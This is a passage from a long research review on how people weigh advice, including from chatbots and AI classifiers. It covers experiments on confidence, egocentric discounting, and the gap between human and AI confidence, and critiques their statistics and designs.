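| Made-up advice, less accurate half | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The precision formula takes no account of distance, but real advisers are sometimes wildly wrong. Someone who knows the subject can reasonably take a distant estimate as a sign that the adviser is wrong, while someone who doesn't may suspect that she is wrong herself. Yaniv explains the difference between the two groups in much the same way. Other studies have found different patterns. *Context of advice* cites one in which distant advice had more influence than near advice, and another in which people gave the most weight to advice at a moderate distance.

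The third experiment also shows why independent advice matters. The computer generated the advice from the participant's own estimate, so it contained no new information, and the average error barely changed, from 65.6 years to 63.4. Participants still gave somewhat more weight to advice that happened to point towards the true date, so they must have had relevant knowledge they had not used in their initial estimates.

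### What an average weight conceals

Although the mean is 0.30, people often don't move about a third of the way towards the advice. Soll and Larrick (2009) looked at individual decisions in four experiments. According to Bednarik and Schultze's account, people chose one estimate outright close to half the time, either keeping their own or adopting the adviser's. They averaged the two in about 20% of cases and used some other weighting in the remaining 30% or so. Himmelstein and Budescu's statistical model gives each person separate probabilities of declining the advice, adopting it and compromising.

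Suppose one participant ignores the advice on six questions out of ten, averages it with her own estimate on two and adopts it on two, giving it a mean weight of 0.30. Another participant moves 30% of the way toward the advice on every question, so her mean weight is also 0.30. If each is as accurate as the adviser and their errors are independent, the second participant reduces her typical error by 24%. The first reduces hers by only 5%, unless she can tell which questions call for adopting the advice. Although their mean weights are the same, only the first participant would gain much by moving partway toward the advice more often.

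The weights people gave to advice were similarly spread out in Yaniv's first experiment: 58% were between 0 and 0.3, 20% were around the middle, and 22% were 0.7 or higher. The lowest group includes small adjustments as well as refusals, so we can't tell from these figures exactly how often people ignored the advice.

People can also give advice too much weight. *Context of advice* describes a 2017 experiment in which Thomas Schultze and colleagues told participants that the advice came from a random number generator. The participants still gave it some weight, about as much as they gave human advisers who weren't labelled as highly expert. In another experiment, pairs of people making visual judgments kept giving too much weight to the less accurate partner, even though it cost them money. So some apparent egocentric discounting may be a failure to adjust enough for the quality of the advice.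 For example, someone who always moved 30% of the way toward an adviser's answer would give a good adviser too little weight and a useless one too much.

### Isolating the effect of confidence

In Yaniv's experiments, the people who took less advice knew more, so they could have been relying on their knowledge rather than their confidence. To separate the two, researchers have tried to change people's confidence directly. *Context of advice* summarises several of these attempts.

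Gino and Moore (2007) had participants estimate a person's weight from a photograph that was clear for some and blurry for others. Those who saw the blurry photograph discounted advice less, and the difference in confidence statistically accounted for part of this effect. Wang and Du (2018) found the same pattern when people estimated the number of coins in a jar from clear or blurred pictures, but confidence accounted for the whole effect in that study.

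Blurring the photograph changes people's confidence, but it also makes their own estimates worse, which is a good reason to take more advice. Whether taking more advice is an improvement depends on what the adviser has seen. The best weight to give the advice rises if the adviser has seen the clear photograph, but it may hardly change if he is working from the same blurry one, because his estimates get worse too.

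See and colleagues (2011) avoided this problem by making some participants feel powerful, which has no obvious effect on how well someone estimates. These participants were more confident and took less advice, and their higher confidence partly explained why they took less. Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer (2012) found that anger had a similar effect, while anxiety lowered confidence and increased the use of advice.

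These experiments are better evidence than Yaniv's that confidence itself influences how people use advice. Confidence may not be the only cause, because power and anxiety can affect other things too, and in most of the studies confidence accounted for only part of the difference. The experiments also don't suggest that making people less confident would be a good remedy. Unlike participants who were not anxious, the anxious ones gave about as much weight to an adviser with a conflict of interest as to one without, and they did not give more weight to an adviser with a good track record.

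### Rival explanations

Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. Someone who dates the Suez Canal to 1905 can recall what led her to that year, but she sees only the adviser's answer, 1830. If people weight estimates by the evidence they can recall, they will favour their own. People who know more will favour theirs more strongly, because they have more evidence to recall.

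Harvey and Fischer instead suggested that people give their own opinion extra weight because they believe they are better than others, just as drivers on average rate themselves better than average. Yaniv replies that this belief doesn't readily explain why participants responded to the quality of the advice and to how much they knew. He also doubts that they were defending an earlier commitment, since they answered in private, earned money for accuracy and did not have to justify anything.

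A third possibility is anchoring, in which considering a number pulls a person's later estimates towards it. If the initial estimate is an anchor, people will adjust too little from it, whether it was their own or someone else's.

Some researchers have tested these explanations by swapping the labels on the two estimates. Harvey and Harries (2004) showed people the adviser's estimate as if it were their own, and their own as if it were the adviser's. People favoured the number labelled as theirs. Anchoring on their initial estimate should have kept them close to it under either label. Trouche and colleagues (2018) made the same swap without telling participants and got the same result. *Context of advice* calls this a serious problem for Yaniv's explanation too, which seems right to me, since relabelling a number doesn't give people more reasons for it.

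although the swap can only fool people who don't remember their answer, so it is weakest as evidence about the answers they had the strongest reasons for.

In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), Soll and Mannes tested Yaniv's explanation against the belief in superiority, using predictions of how many points basketball teams would score. Participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimates, but averaged when combining two estimates from other people, although they had received identical feedback about accuracy in both cases. They also gave their own estimates more weight than their own ratings of relative ability would have justified, so a belief in superiority could explain at most part of the extra weight.

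Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) note that people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. If someone gives her own estimate a weight of 0.7 and divides the remaining 0.3 among eight equally accurate, independent advisers, her typical error falls by 29%. Giving all nine estimates equal weight would reduce it by 67%.

Trouche and colleagues suggest that people give their own opinion extra weight because it protects them from advisers whose interests differ from theirs and who may want to mislead them. Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* makes a similar evolutionary argument. *Context of advice* adds that advisers may also honestly misunderstand a problem, or think less hard about it because it isn't theirs. On this view, discounting advice is a sensible default that people carry into experiments where the adviser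 has no reason to deceive them. This account is compatible with any of the other explanations because it concerns why the habit exists rather than how it works, but it also makes the habit hard to test in the laboratory.

These experiments suggest that people favour a number partly because they believe it is theirs, and that their confidence strengthens or weakens this preference. Correcting people's confidence should therefore help them use advice better, but they would probably still discount it somewhat.

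### When the adviser is an algorithm

People discounted statistical forecasts long before chatbots existed. In Lim and O'Connor (1995), participants who combined a statistical forecast with their own gave their own about twice as much weight. More recent research often tests instead whether people prefer advice from an algorithm or from another person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people can give more weight to an algorithm when they think it suits the task, a pattern known as algorithm appreciation. Other experiments have found the opposite. In one that *Context of advice* cites, people gave identical stock price forecasts less weight when told the forecasts came from a statistical model rather than a human expert.

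Neither result settles whether people give algorithms less weight than their own judgment. Someone who gives other people's advice a weight of 0.25 and an algorithm's advice 0.40 prefers the algorithm to other people, but she still trusts herself more than either. If the algorithm is much more accurate than she is, she may even be underweighting its advice more than she underweights other people's.

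Fu and Hanaki's working paper *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (2024, revised February 2026) compares an AI with human advisers. In the main experiment, 87 students in Osaka read 30 Japanese news articles and estimated how much of each was written by people rather than by GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They then saw an estimate from either GPT-4 or another participant and could revise their own. Participants relied more on GPT-4, although its average accuracy (72.1%) was almost the same as that of the other participants (71.9%). The preference may be specific to this task, since people could reasonably expect an AI to be good at recognising AI-written text.

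The group that received GPT-4's advice improved from 70.3% to 73.4% accuracy, slightly above the accuracy of the advice itself. Combining two imperfect estimates can produce such a gain even when neither is especially good. A second experiment added advice from linguists, whom participants trusted more than their peers. Whether they trusted the linguists more than ChatGPT depended on which wave of the experiment was used for the comparison, and Fu and Hanaki think beliefs about AI detection may have changed between waves.

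They also separate two decisions that the weight of advice combines: whether to use the advice and how far to move toward it. When the advice was further from their own estimate, participants were more likely to use it but moved a smaller share of the way toward it. This may help explain why earlier studies disagree about the effect of distance, since the average weight can rise or fall depending on which of these two changes is larger.

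*Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that people give a chatbot too little weight. At Berkeley, 118 students answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions on 25 academic subjects. For each question, they divided 100% among four options, saw the advice, and could then change the percentages. The study measured the weight of advice as the increase in the percentage on the recommended option, divided by the largest increase possible. For example, a student who went from 20% to 50% moved 30 of a possible 80 points, which gives a weight of about 0.38.

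Students gave the advice a mean weight of 0.367. Zhang calculated that a constant weight of 0.61 would have given the best scores. All the advice came from a version of GPT-3.5. Some students believed it came from a human expert, but this made no significant difference to the weight they gave it. Zhang warns that "expert" was a vague label and that the study was too small to detect an effect of the size observed. Students gave the advice about 6 percentage points more weight on subjects they were uncomfortable with than on subjects they were comfortable with. This fits the experiments on task difficulty, though comfort with a subject isn't the same as self-confidence on a single question.

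Zhang used the Brier score, where lower is better and spreading the percentages evenly scores 0.75. The students' revised answers averaged 0.673. If they had given the advice their own mean weight of 0.367 every time, they would have scored 0.588, and raising that constant weight to 0.61 would have improved the score only to 0.556. Most of the loss therefore came from using the advice unevenly, with some students ignoring it and others moving too far toward it. They also divided the rest of their confidence badly among the other options. The incentives may explain part of this, since a prize for the top five scorers rewards extreme answers.

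When students gave the chatbot's recommended option a probability of 10% or less after seeing the advice, it was correct 42% of the time. Overconfidence in their own answers can't fully explain this, because they also misjudged the chatbot. They underestimated its accuracy on 10 of the 25 subjects, many of them in the social sciences, and overestimated it in elementary mathematics. The weight in the precision formula depends only on the ratio of the two parties' errors, so underrating the adviser can lower the weight on advice as much as overrating oneself. The best weight would be higher for a more accurate model than GPT-3.5, and students who still gave its advice a weight of 0.367 would lose more.

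Experience seems to reduce the problem without removing it. *The Confidence Equation*, by Kyootai Lee, Wooje Cho and colleagues in the Journal of Management Studies, summarises six studies in which people estimated corporate credit ratings, saw an AI's estimate and decided whether to adjust their own. As in Osaka, participants were more likely to adjust when the AI's estimate was far from theirs, but their final answers stayed closer to their original estimates. Those who moved further towards the AI made smaller errors. The tendency was slightly stronger with human advisers, and full-time employees behaved much like the other participants. The researchers attribute it to anchoring, but favouring an estimate simply because it is one's own would have the same effect, and the experiments with swapped labels support that explanation.

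Over three sessions with feedback, participants' initial estimates moved closer to the AI's, and their accuracy improved. The weight of advice can't capture this influence, because it includes only changes people make after seeing the advice. A participant who has learned to estimate as the AI does has little left to change, and her weight of advice could be close to zero.

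## Experiments on the gap between human and AI confidence

Researchers compared people's trust in a machine with their confidence in their own skill long before AI systems displayed probabilities. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers, and could leave a controller on or do its job by hand. Lee and his supervisor, Neville Moray, reported the main result in a 1994 article, which was that people tended to use the automation when they trusted it more than themselves and to take over when they trusted themselves more.

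Trust here means a person's own opinion of how reliable the AI is, which can differ from the confidence the AI displays. Someone can see "85%" on the screen and think the AI is right about 60% of the time. Experiments on the confidence gap have used both quantities, and results for one don't necessarily apply to the other.

### Trust minus self-confidence

Lee and Moray's model predicts how much a person uses a controller in one trial from how much she used it in the previous trial, her trust and self-confidence, and her general leaning towards automation. In simplified form,

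$$U_t = \phi\,U_{t-1} + \beta\,(T_t - S_t) + b + e_t$$

where $U_t$ is her use of the controller in trial *t*, $T_t$ is her trust in it, $S_t$ is her confidence in controlling the plant manually, *b* is her leaning and $e_t$ is random error. In Lee's dissertation, a time series model of this kind accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. A further experiment with different faults replicated the result.

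The fit is very good, but some of it comes from the other terms. Someone who left a controller on in the last trial will probably leave it on in this one, and the term *b* captures lasting differences between people, which corresponded to their general attitudes to automation. The formula also includes trust and self-confidence only as a difference, so gaining a point of trust has the same predicted effect as losing a point of self-confidence. A good fit doesn't confirm that the two effects are equal, because a model with a separate coefficient for each might fit just as well or better.

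Trust also took several trials to change after a fault, whereas an AI's displayed confidence can fall from 95% to 55% between one case and the next.

*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) describes three experiments in which people chose when to use automation. In the first, participants managed a simulated warehouse while doing a second task. In the other two, they had to detect hostile ships. As in the pasteurisation plant, people used the automation more when they had higher trust in it and lower self-confidence.

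Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, found by contrast that people's decisions to accept or reject an AI's suggestions depended on their self-confidence, not on their confidence in the AI. They gave participants good and bad experiences with the AI's suggestions and modelled how both kinds of confidence changed. If this finding holds generally, subtracting one confidence from the other is a mistake, because only self-confidence affects the decision.

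Chong and colleagues also found that participants often blamed themselves for bad outcomes and kept relying on an AI that performed poorly. A difference score, trust in the AI minus self-confidence, can describe this cycle. For example, a participant might start with trust of 80 and self-confidence of 65. If she follows a wrong suggestion and blames mostly herself, her trust might fall to 75 and her self-confidence to 55. The AI's error has then widened the difference from 15 to 20, which makes her more likely to follow the AI.

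Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers and collected 936 examples of their AI use. People who were more confident in their own ability to do a task reported more critical thinking, and people who were more confident in the AI reported less. The survey relied on people's own accounts of how hard they thought. Someone can also think hard about an AI's answer and then accept it, so the survey can't show how often either kind of confidence led people to switch answers.

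### Self-confidence when the AI's figure stays the same

The simplest way to study self-confidence is to keep the information about the AI's reliability the same for every question. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* did this with visual puzzles in which participants choose the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. The 27 participants, all master's students, picked an answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and then saw the AI's answer. They earned 10 shekels for each correct answer. They were told that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, but saw no confidence rating for individual puzzles.

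The analysis covers 206 cases in which the participant's initial answer differed from the AI's. Participants adopted the AI's answer in 81.8% of cases when they had rated their confidence at 1, and in 35.9% when they had rated it at 5. In a regression that controlled for whether the participant and the AI were right, each one-point increase in confidence multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75).

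Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 81.8% means odds of about 4.5 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.58 four times gives roughly 0.5 to 1, or 34%, which is close to the observed 35.9%. The ends of the confidence interval would give 16% and 59%, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain but its size is not. The researchers ran this analysis after the experiment and call it exploratory.

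Percentages elsewhere in the paper imply that the AI was right in 108 of the 206 cases (52%), far below the advertised 76%. An AI's error rate is often higher when people disagree with it than it is overall. Across the whole task, participants' initial answers were right only 37% of the time, yet their confidence averaged 3.66 out of 5.

The AI's confidence figure never changed, so the gap between it and a participant's confidence depended only on the participant's confidence. The data would look the same whether participants were comparing their confidence with the AI's or keeping answers they felt sure of.

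### When both confidence levels vary

*AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), from the same group as the noisy-image experiments mentioned earlier, let both human and AI confidence vary. In the study, 75 people each sorted 192 of these distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. They gave an initial answer and rated their confidence in it as low, medium or high. Then they saw the AI's probabilities as coloured shading on the 16 options, darker for higher probabilities, and gave a final answer. Each person worked with only one of three AI systems, which were on average less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate.

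The researchers looked at images where a person's initial answer differed from the AI's, and calculated how often people switched answers at each level of their own confidence and four levels of the AI's. People switched most when they were unsure and the AI was confident. They also switched more when their AI system was more accurate. Neither the person's confidence nor the AI's was enough on its own to predict whether people would switch, which counts against the idea that only self-confidence matters, at least on this task.

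*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) cites this experiment as showing that the difference between human and AI confidence drives reliance. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a review, also says that the difference influences whether people follow the AI. But the experiment shows only that each confidence level has an effect. If the difference alone mattered, people would be equally likely to follow the AI whenever the difference was the same, however confident they and the AI were. Tejeda and colleagues plotted the switch rates but didn't test this.

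The effect of the AI's accuracy is a problem for the simplest version of the gap account. People switched more often when the same shade of green came from a better system, so they weren't responding only to the displayed confidence. Feedback after every image meant they could learn that a dark shade was less reliable from a poor system than from a good one. They may still have been comparing their own confidence with the AI's, but using their own estimate of its chance of being right instead of the confidence shown on the screen.

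Tejeda and colleagues also calculated the most accurate policy for deciding when to take the advice. For each combination of human and AI confidence, that policy is to take the AI's answer either always or never. People's average switch rates were usually in between. In a companion experiment with 60 people who saw the advice together with the image, the average policy was still more accurate than 97%, 87% and 92% of randomly generated policies for the three systems. However, random policies are easy to beat because most of them don't use confidence sensibly. The results therefore show that people used the two confidence levels in roughly the right direction, but not that they were close to the best possible accuracy.

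### Hiding the AI's confidence

If people compare the AI's confidence with their own, hiding the AI's confidence should change when they switch answers. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 135 people and the same kind of images. Sixty-six saw the AI's confidence as shading on all the options, and 69 saw only its top choice in a single shade of green. Participants again switched less when they were more confident in their initial answer.

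| AI system | Change in odds of switching when confidence was shown | Change in odds of a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | +56% | −23% |
| About as accurate | +41% | No significant change |
| More accurate than people | −30% | +14% |

Suppose people switch on 30% of images when they can't see the AI's confidence. Raising the odds of switching by 56% would bring this to 40%, and lowering them by 30% would bring it to 23%.

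Showing the AI's confidence therefore led people to switch more when the AI was inaccurate and less when it was accurate. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that calibration explains this. The least accurate system also had the largest calibration error, so the shading that showed its confidence may have misled people into giving up good answers. With the most accurate system, the shading let people see when the AI was unsure, and they relied on it less when their own confidence was high. Without the shading, they may have reasoned that this AI was usually right and deferred to it even on images they had recognised. This fits the idea that people compare their own confidence with the AI's, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not vary accuracy and calibration separately.

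The result is harder to interpret because the shaded display, unlike the other, also revealed the AI's second and third choices. Someone who had answered "dog" might have seen "cat" in dark green and "bear" in pale green, and realised that the animal was a bear. That would count as changing her answer, although she hadn't adopted the AI's answer and hadn't switched because of a comparison of confidence levels.

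The group's earlier study, with 132 people, provides less evidence about the gap. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues showed the AI's probabilities alongside the image from the start and grouped final answers by the person's confidence and the AI's. People's answers were much more accurate than the AI's when they reported low confidence, and about as accurate when they reported high confidence. The researchers conclude that people don't defer too much to the AI even when they are unsure.

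But participants gave these ratings after seeing the AI's answer, so the ratings don't measure initial self-confidence. People who started out unsure and accepted a confident AI's answer may have reported high confidence. The low-confidence group would then consist mostly of images on which the AI hadn't helped.

### Deciding to move, and deciding how far

Vodrahalli and colleagues measured human and AI confidence on the same continuous bar and had by far the largest sample, more than 1,100 crowdworkers. In the main experiments, 436 Americans judged the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or whether a person earned at least $50,000. Each task had 32 cases. Participants marked their answer, saw the advice and could then move their mark.

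The advice was the average answer of about 50 earlier participants. Half the participants believed it came from an AI and half from a person, but everyone read that the source was 80% accurate. The researchers also randomly shifted half of the advice by 20% of the bar's width, either towards or away from the correct answer. The confidence of the advice therefore varied partly by chance, even for the same painting.

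The researchers describe people's responses in two stages. In the activation stage, a person decides whether to use the advice at all, which they measured as moving the mark by at least 3.5% of the bar's width. In the integration stage, the person decides how far to move the mark. The label on the advice affected the first stage. People responded to "AI" advice about six percentage points more often than to "human" advice on paintings, cities and incomes, and about six points less often on sarcasm, where most expected humans to do better. Among responses that changed, the weight of advice was about the same under both labels.

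The researchers fitted a separate regression for each stage. The coefficients for confidence show the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase, and those for agreement compare advice on the person's side of the bar with advice on the opposite side.

| | Activation (change in log-odds of moving) | Integration (change in certainty about the initial answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Person's initial confidence | −0.584 | −0.212 |
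| Confidence of the advice | +0.218 | +0.025 |
| Advice agrees with initial answer | −1.555 | +0.661 |
| Belief that this source is the better one | +0.244 | +0.001 |

In the activation stage, an increase of one standard deviation in self-confidence cut the odds of moving by 44%, while the same increase in confidence in the advice raised them by 24%. People were also less likely to move when the advice agreed with them. Some had no room to become surer because they were already at the end of the bar.

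The integration outcome is positive when a person becomes surer of her initial answer and negative when she becomes less sure. Vodrahalli and colleagues interpret the coefficient of −0.212 as showing that confident people change their answers less. This interpretation fits when the advice agrees with the initial answer, since confident people have less certainty to gain. But when the advice disagrees, the same negative coefficient means that confident people lose more certainty, perhaps because they start further from the advice and have more certainty to lose.

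The coefficient of +0.025 for the confidence of the advice is similarly ambiguous. Confident advice should make people surer when it agrees with them and less sure when it disagrees. The regression combines the two situations, so the effects may largely cancel out. One would expect a coefficient close to zero even if people paid close attention to how confident the advice was.

The activation results were similar in Britain and in a sample from several Asian countries. The coefficients for self-confidence and the confidence of the advice were −0.491 and +0.146 in Britain, and −0.355 and +0.143 in the Asian sample. In another experiment, the researchers told separate groups that the same advice about paintings was 65%, 80% or 95% accurate. The effect of the advice's confidence was 0.196 in the 65% group, 0.156 in the 80% group and 0.088 in the 95% group. Perhaps people who think an adviser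 is nearly always right pay less attention to how confident its advice is, but the uncertainty in each estimate (about 0.05) is too large to be confident of a trend.

In the final experiment, 37 dermatologists from seven countries decided from photographs whether to biopsy skin lesions. The advice came from a real AI model, although some participants believed it came from a person. The advice was right 83.3% of the time, and the dermatologists' accuracy rose from about 68% to 74% after they saw it. They moved their marks in only 30% of cases. The activation coefficients were −0.531 for their own confidence and +0.260 for the model's, close to those of the crowdworkers. More experienced dermatologists were less likely to respond to the advice. The two confidence effects therefore also appear among experts working in their own field, though 37 volunteers are a small sample.

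### What the gap account predicts

To test whether people respond to the gap itself, let *H* be a person's self-confidence, *A* the AI confidence, both in percentage points, and *p* the probability that she switches when the two answers differ. A logistic model with separate effects is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 - \beta_H H + \beta_A A$$

Rearranging the right-hand side separates the gap from everything else:

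$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_A (A - H) + (\beta_A - \beta_H) H$$

If $\beta_H$ and $\beta_A$ are equal, the last term disappears and only the gap affects switching, so the two confidence levels have equal and opposite effects. Someone who is 60% sure when the AI is 80% sure would then switch as often as someone who is 75% sure when the AI is 95% sure, because the gap is 20 points in both cases. The table shows the switch rates predicted by three sets of invented coefficients, with $\beta_0$ chosen so that the first switch rate is always 50%.

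| Effect per percentage point | Person 60%, AI 80% | Person 75%, AI 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (0.04 each) | 50% | 50% |
| Self-confidence counts more (0.06 against 0.02) | 50% | 35% |
| AI confidence counts more (0.02 against 0.06) | 50% | 65% |

In all three rows, people switch more when the AI is surer and less when they are surer themselves, so finding both effects, as the noisy-image experiment did, doesn't distinguish the rows. A regression that includes only the gap can't distinguish them either, because it forces the two coefficients to be equal in size. Researchers have to include *H* as well and test whether its coefficient is zero. Distinguishing a 50% switch rate from a 35% one would take roughly 180 disagreements at each pair of confidence levels, and more if the same people supply many of them. The puzzle study had 206 disagreements in total.

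Equal gaps in percentage points don't always give equally good reasons to switch, so the scale used to measure the gap also matters. Suppose the person's and the AI's errors are independent and both confidence levels are calibrated. If the person is 60% confident and the AI is 80% confident, the odds in favour of the AI's answer are 4 divided by 1.5, which gives it a 73% chance of being right. At 75% against 95%, the odds are 19 divided by 3, which gives it an 86% chance and the person a stronger reason to switch. If switching depended on the gap in log-odds instead of percentage points, people would switch equally often at 60% against 80% and at 75% against 89%.

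### Which data can test it

The test needs a probability from the person before the advice, a probability from the AI for the same case, and a record of who switched, and no study described here provides all three.

| Study | Person's confidence | AI side of the comparison | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | Confidence in manual control | Trust in the automation | Use of a controller |
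| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* | Five-point rating | A constant 76% | Switching |
| Tejeda and colleagues | Low, medium or high | Probability for each image | Switching |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues | Position on a bar | Position on the same bar | Any movement of the mark |

The bar comes closest because it measures both parties' confidence in the same units. However, the published coefficients are per standard deviation, while the gap account concerns equal steps along the bar. The coefficients are 0.218 for the advice's confidence and 0.584 for participants' own, so equal steps would have equally large effects on activation only if the standard deviation of the advice's confidence were 37% of that of participants' own.

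That is very unlikely. On a bar from −100 to +100, the random shifts moved half of the advice by 40 points. Wherever the advice was before the shift, this alone gives its distance from the midpoint a standard deviation of at least 16 points. Participants' own confidence would then need a standard deviation of about 44. It would be only 29 if they had spread their answers evenly along the bar, and it could reach its maximum of 50 only if half the answers were exactly at the midpoint and half at the ends. With evenly spread answers, a step in a person's own confidence would have at least one and a half times the effect of a step in the advice's confidence.

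So the confidence gap alone probably doesn't explain activation, and self-confidence matters more. But moving the mark isn't the same as switching answers, since a participant who goes from +60 to +40 has responded to the advice without changing her answer. The figures also include cases where the advice agreed with the participant. In those cases, people near the end of the bar had little room to move, which makes self-confidence look more influential than it would among disagreements alone.

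Vodrahalli and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could run the proper test. They would keep only the cases where the advice was on the opposite side of the bar from the participant's first answer, count a switch whenever the participant's mark crossed the midpoint, and estimate the effects of the participant's confidence and the advice's confidence per point on the bar. The bar doesn't measure probabilities, but the test only requires that participants read a position on it the same way for their own answer and for the advice.

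Unequal coefficients wouldn't prove that people ignore the gap. A participant might compare the two confidence levels but discount the AI's figure first. Suppose she believes that an AI's confidence above 50% is always twice as far from 50% as it should be. When she is 60% confident and the AI displays 80%, she reads its figure as 65% and switches to its answer. When she is 75% confident and the AI displays 95%, she reads its figure as 72.5% and keeps her own answer. A regression on the displayed figures would give the AI's confidence half the weight of hers. Asking participants how likely they think the AI is to be right would reveal the discounting, and would also connect the displayed figure with the trust that Lee measured.

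### Hard cases make both parties unsure

In most of these experiments, self-confidence varied because some cases were harder than others. A noisier image makes people less confident, but it also makes the AI less confident and less accurate. Tejeda and colleagues found correlations of 0.28, 0.43 and 0.47 between people's confidence and that of the three AI systems. When people seem to respond to their own confidence or to the AI's, they may therefore be responding to the other, or to the difficulty of the case.

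The correlation between self-confidence and AI confidence can hide a real effect. Suppose that this correlation is 0.47, and that an increase of one standard deviation lowers the log-odds of switching by 0.6 for self-confidence and raises them by 0.3 for AI confidence. An analysis of AI confidence alone would find an effect of about 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.47, or 0.02. The AI's confidence would seem to make almost no difference, because it is highest on easy cases, where people are sure of themselves and rarely switch. An analysis of self-confidence alone would find an effect of about −0.46 instead of −0.6. Someone who examined the two separately could wrongly conclude that only self-confidence matters.

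Including both in the same regression fixes this if there are enough cases where they differ. The most useful cases, where the person is unsure and the AI is confident, were rare on the less noisy images. When people had low confidence, the most accurate AI was highly confident only 14% of the time on these images, compared with 36% on the noisier ones. Most of the experiment's evidence about unsure people facing a confident AI therefore comes from images that were difficult for everyone, and people may treat advice differently there. For example, they may distrust a confident answer about a nearly unrecognisable picture.

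Disagreements are also an unusual sample of cases. If a person is 75% sure and the AI is 95% sure, they will usually agree. When they don't, one of them may, for example, have misread the question or noticed a detail the other missed. The 60/80 and 75/95 disagreements could therefore differ in more than confidence levels.

Vodrahalli and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by allowing each case and each participant a different baseline in their regressions. The self-confidence effect therefore depends partly on comparing people who felt more or less sure about the same painting. They also randomly shifted how confident the advice looked, so the effect of that confidence on activation can't be entirely a result of difficulty. They didn't randomise self-confidence, so the people who were surer may simply have known more, as in Yaniv's experiments.

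### Changing self-confidence directly

Stronger evidence would come from changing people's self-confidence while keeping the cases and the AI the same. The experiments on power and emotion in the previous section came fairly close, but their participants took advice from other people.

Making a task harder doesn't reliably lower people's self-confidence. In Patton's warehouse experiment, participants' self-confidence was no different under high workload than under low, and they used the automation equally often. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a drop in self-confidence leads to more use. The second experiment had four levels of difficulty, and use of the automation differed between the easiest and the hardest. But participants rated their trust and self-confidence only at the end, so it isn't known whether either changed between levels. In the third experiment, use of the automation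 varied with how demanding participants found the task and with changes in the difference between their trust and self-confidence.

Chong and colleagues changed people's self-confidence through experience. But a run of bad outcomes can change a person's confidence in the AI and in herself at the same time, so researchers have to separate the effects with a statistical model.

A cleaner experiment could begin by giving half the participants easy practice questions and the other half hard ones, without AI. Everyone would then judge the same new cases with the same AI. The practice would have to change participants' confidence without changing their accuracy, which the researchers could check from their initial answers. If the group with easy practice switched to the AI's answer less often, self-confidence would be the most likely cause. The researchers could also randomly raise or lower the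 AI's displayed confidence, as Vodrahalli and colleagues did with their shifted advice, to measure how much the person's confidence and the AI's confidence each matter on equally difficult cases.

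## Misjudged competence as a cause of wrong reliance

Confident people switch to the AI's answer less often, which lowers their accuracy only when their confidence is misplaced. People who overestimate their competence will keep wrong answers that the AI could have corrected, while those who underestimate it will give up right answers when the AI is wrong. Misjudging one's own competence could therefore cause both under-reliance and over-reliance. This is hard to test because people who misjudge themselves often also know less about the task, which itself causes mistakes.

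### Four combinations of confidence and correctness

Ma and colleagues sort individual answers by whether they are right and whether the person's confidence is high or low. High confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one is a confidence-correctness match, and the other two combinations are mismatches. The table gives an invented example of each combination from the income task, and the AI disagrees with the participant in all four.

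| Her answer | Actual income | Combination | If she acts on her confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Over", 95% sure, for a surgeon | Over | Match | She keeps a right answer |
| "Over", 95% sure, for a sales manager | Under | Mismatch (overconfident) | She keeps a wrong answer, which is under-reliance |
| "Under", 55% sure, for a young carpenter | Under | Mismatch (underconfident) | She gives up a right answer, which is over-reliance |
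| "Under", 55% sure, for a part-time nurse | Over | Match | She gives up a wrong answer |

A single mismatch, meaning a right answer given with low confidence or a wrong answer given with high confidence, doesn't show that a person misjudged their own competence. If they are perfectly calibrated, 55 of every 100 answers they give at 55% confidence are right, and all 55 count as mismatches. The same is true of the AI that Ma and colleagues used. They chose 20 profiles so that its confidence averaged 60% on ten of them, where it was right six times, and 90% on the other ten, where it was right nine times. The AI was calibrated in both halves, yet seven of its 20 answers were mismatches (six right answers at low confidence and one wrong answer at high confidence). Eliminating those seven would require better discrimination, which is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong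 ones.

### Poor calibration and wrong final answers

In their first study, Ma and colleagues had 94 Americans judge these 20 profiles. Fifty of them saw the AI's confidence as well as its answer. When their initial answers differed from the AI's, these participants' final answers were wrong more often if the initial answer was a mismatch than if it was a match.

That result is weaker evidence about misjudgment than it seems. Suppose people switch in 60% of disagreements when they are unsure and 30% when they are confident, whether or not they are right, and the four combinations of confidence and correctness are equally common. When confidence matches correctness, people end up wrong in 30% of the cases where they were confident and right and 40% of those where they were unsure and wrong, an average of 35%. When it doesn't match, they end up wrong in 70% of the cases where they were confident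 and wrong and 60% of those where they were unsure and right, an average of 65%. The 30-point gap equals the difference between the two switch rates, so the finding mostly reflects the fact that unsure people switch more.

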